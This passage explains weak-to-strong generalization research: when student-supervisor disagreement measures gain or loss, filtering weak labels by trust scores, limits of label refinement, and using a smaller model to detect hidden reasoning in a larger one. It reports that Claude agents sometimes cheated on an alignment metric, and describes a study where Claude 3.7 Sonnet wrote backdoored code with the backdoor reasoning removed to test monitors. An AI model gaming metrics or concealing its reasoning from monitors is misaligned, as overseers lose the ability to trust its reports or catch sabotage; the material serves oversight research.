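If delivery really is free in one wording, the student can't learn the right answers, which breaks the second assumption. The misfit is still 6.25, but now it measures how much worse the student is than the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues saw the same reversal when they swapped the two models' roles, with an eight-layer network supervising a two-layer one. The misfit then matched the student's loss in accuracy.

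Size alone doesn't determine whether disagreement measures a gain or a loss. In another test, Charikar and colleagues cut the data for the networks' initial training from 20,000 examples to 1,250. The eight-layer network learned less useful internal features than the two-layer one, and when the larger network trained on the smaller one's labels, their disagreement again measured a loss.

On real data, the inequality was only approximately true. A large pretrained model, the student, learned to predict properties of molecules from eight small models in turn. For lipophilicity (how well a molecule dissolves in fat), the lowest of the eight upper bounds on the student's error was 0.90, but the actual error was 1.07. For solubility in water, the lowest bound was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and the actual error was 1.39. Picking the supervisor with the lowest bound still produced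 the best student in both cases. On a third dataset, it produced a student with an error of 5.00, when another supervisor would have given 3.84.

The other assumptions seem less critical. Charikar and colleagues tried three non-convex sets of functions, and the misfit still closely matched the improvement. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, where models choose between categories. Without convexity, its version of the result averages several strong models and has an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

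Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a student that learns the closest linear fit to its labels, whether or not it could learn the right answers. If $e = w - f$ is the supervisor's error and $Q$ picks out the part of a function that the student can't represent, then

$$d(w,f) - d(s,f) = \|Qe\|^2 - \|Qf\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the average squared value. The student gains by leaving out errors it can't represent and loses by leaving out parts of the truth it can't represent. In the jacket example, the gain is 6.25 − 0 when the supervisor forgets delivery once, and 0 − 6.25 when delivery really is free in one wording.

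Someone who sees only the two models' answers can't distinguish these cases, because the answers are the same in each. Li and Cai prove that the problem remains even with unlimited unlabelled data. In their example, the misfit is 1 in two possible worlds, but training makes the student's error 1 higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. Only correct labels can show which world is real.

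### Which supervisors and labels to trust

A less accurate supervisor can be the better one to learn from. In the jacket example, a supervisor that answers 63 and 83 equally often has a squared error of 100, but the student learns the average, 73, which is right. A supervisor that always answers 70 has a squared error of 9, and the student inherits all of it. Li and Cai therefore propose choosing supervisors by the errors the student will inherit. They show that weighting several supervisors by their accuracy can be far from the best choice.

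*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression. The student copies the supervisor's error in full on the patterns it learns and suppresses that error elsewhere. Anything the supervisor can't represent also limits how good the student can become.

Another approach is to keep only the labels that are probably right. In *Trust Functions* (2026), Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi train a small neural network to predict from the supervisor's hidden state whether its answer is correct:

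1. The supervisor answers questions with known answers, and the network learns to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the hidden state at the last token.
2. The supervisor answers new questions, and the network gives each answer a trust score.
3. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

For general-knowledge questions, the network was trained on one benchmark and then applied to others. It had an AUROC of 0.92, and 98% of the answers it kept were right. The table compares students trained on equal numbers of examples.

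| Task | Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| AIME mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

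Much of the improvement came from training on weak labels, even without filtering. For general knowledge, random weak labels raised accuracy by 6.6 points, and filtering added only 1.1. PGR would obscure this because it measures improvement from the supervisor's accuracy. Even the untrained student would have a PGR of (79.4 − 52.6)/(87.0 − 52.6), or 78%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement from the untrained student's accuracy, which is a stricter test.

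In chess, the Qwen3 student did better with trusted weak labels than with the dataset's official answers. One reason is that some moves the dataset marked as wrong were stronger than the official ones, according to a chess engine. But the choice of puzzles mattered more. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's moves with the official ones on the same puzzles, accuracy fell only from 44.1% to 43.6%.

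The method needs questions with known answers to train the network, and it works less well when the task format changes, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. Within those limits, it could also help a checker, because a disagreement with the reference model is weaker evidence against the smaller model when the reference model's hidden states suggest that the reference answer is wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues didn't test this use.

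A high score on a weak-to-strong benchmark may not carry over to other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset in seven days, while a team of Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished in production. Anthropic also found that the agents sometimes cheated on the metric in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated.

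### Can the strong model repair the labels first?

In label refinement, the strong model reads questions with the weak model's answers, then writes new answers to use as training labels. Ideally, the weak answers show the strong model what kind of response people want, and it writes better answers of that kind.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, argue that neither this method nor direct training on weak labels is consistent, meaning that neither gets arbitrarily close to the right answers as the amount of data grows. In their model, a strong language model already knows several "concepts", or ways of answering, and must infer from the weak model's examples which one to use. Because it doesn't know how the weak model's mistakes distort those examples, it generally keeps giving some probability to the wrong concepts.

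Suppose the weak model has learned that this shop's discounts don't cover delivery, but sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes. Some of its wrong totals may happen to match what the total would be if discounts did cover delivery. The strong model would then sometimes apply the wrong rule when it rewrites the labels, even if its own arithmetic is perfect.

Somerstep and colleagues describe a procedure that is consistent because it estimates and removes the weak model's distortion. They present it as an ideal that may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Their result shows that more weakly labelled data won't necessarily remove the remaining errors, but it depends on a simplified model of how language models choose answers, so it doesn't show that refinement is useless.

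### Using a small model to predict a larger one

A small model can also check a larger one without training it. If the larger model's written steps leave out reasoning that affects its answer, the next step may be hard for a smaller model to predict. In 2025, Ivanova, Wong and colleagues tested whether this difficulty could reveal the hidden reasoning.

The larger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved programming problems. For some of them, it had to add a backdoor, so that a secret input would make the program give a wrong result. The researchers simulated hidden reasoning by deleting random sentences from the solutions, or by having Claude remove the passages about the backdoor. QwQ-32B, the smaller model, then read the solutions, and the researchers compared two scores:

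- **Perplexity:** calculated from QwQ's token probabilities.
- **Step prediction:** how often QwQ could predict the next sentence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether each prediction captured the point of the real sentence.

Average perplexity was 20% higher for solutions that openly discussed a backdoor than for honest ones, but the scores of individual solutions overlapped heavily. In the hardest test, which was to distinguish honest solutions from those with the backdoor passages removed, perplexity did little better than guessing, while step prediction had an AUROC of 0.925. Comparing the meaning of whole steps again worked better than comparing tokens.

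Asking a model whether steps were missing didn't work well. Qwen3-8B flagged missing steps in 13% of the complete honest solutions, but in only 31% of the honest solutions with a fifth of their sentences removed. It also flagged missing steps in 52% of the solutions in which the backdoor reasoning was fully written out.

These results may not carry over to real hidden reasoning. Deleting sentences can leave obvious gaps, whereas a model that deliberately hid its reasoning might write text without such gaps. Claude also both wrote the solutions and judged the predictions. Ivanova and colleagues call their results inconclusive and advise against using the methods in their current state.

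A surprising step may also be correct, since the larger model may be using a better method. Ivanova and colleagues suggest comparing each score with scores for reasoning that people or trusted models have checked. They also warn against using a predictor distilled from the larger model, because the predictor may share that model's suspicious behavior.

### When the checked model overtakes its reference

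A model that starts out weaker than its reference may overtake it after further training, and you can't tell from the disagreement rate when this happens. In the earlier example with four-option questions and independent errors, models with accuracies of 70% and 90% disagree on 36% of the questions, whichever one is the reference.

| | Checking the 70% model against the 90% model | Checking the 90% model against the 70% model |
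|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 36% | 36% |
| Flags that are correct | 81% | 25% |
| Wrong answers that are flagged | 97% | 90% |

If a program replaced every flagged answer with the reference's answer, the 70% model's accuracy would rise to 90%, but the 90% model's would fall to 70%. Training the stronger model to agree with the weaker one could similarly lower its accuracy, since some students lost accuracy during longer training.

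A weaker reference can still help identify which answers people should review. In this example, the comparison flags 36% of answers, and these include 90% of the stronger model's mistakes. It doesn't flag mistakes that both models share, so it works less well for a student that has copied its supervisor's errors.

People can check whether the smaller model has become more accurate than its reference by reviewing a random sample of the disagreements and counting how often each model is right. In a sample of 20 from the four-option example, they would expect the checked model to be wrong in about 16 if it was the weaker model and about 5 if it was the stronger one. They would need a larger sample if the two models were close in accuracy, and a separate sample for each subject, since a model may surpass its reference in mathematics but not in law.
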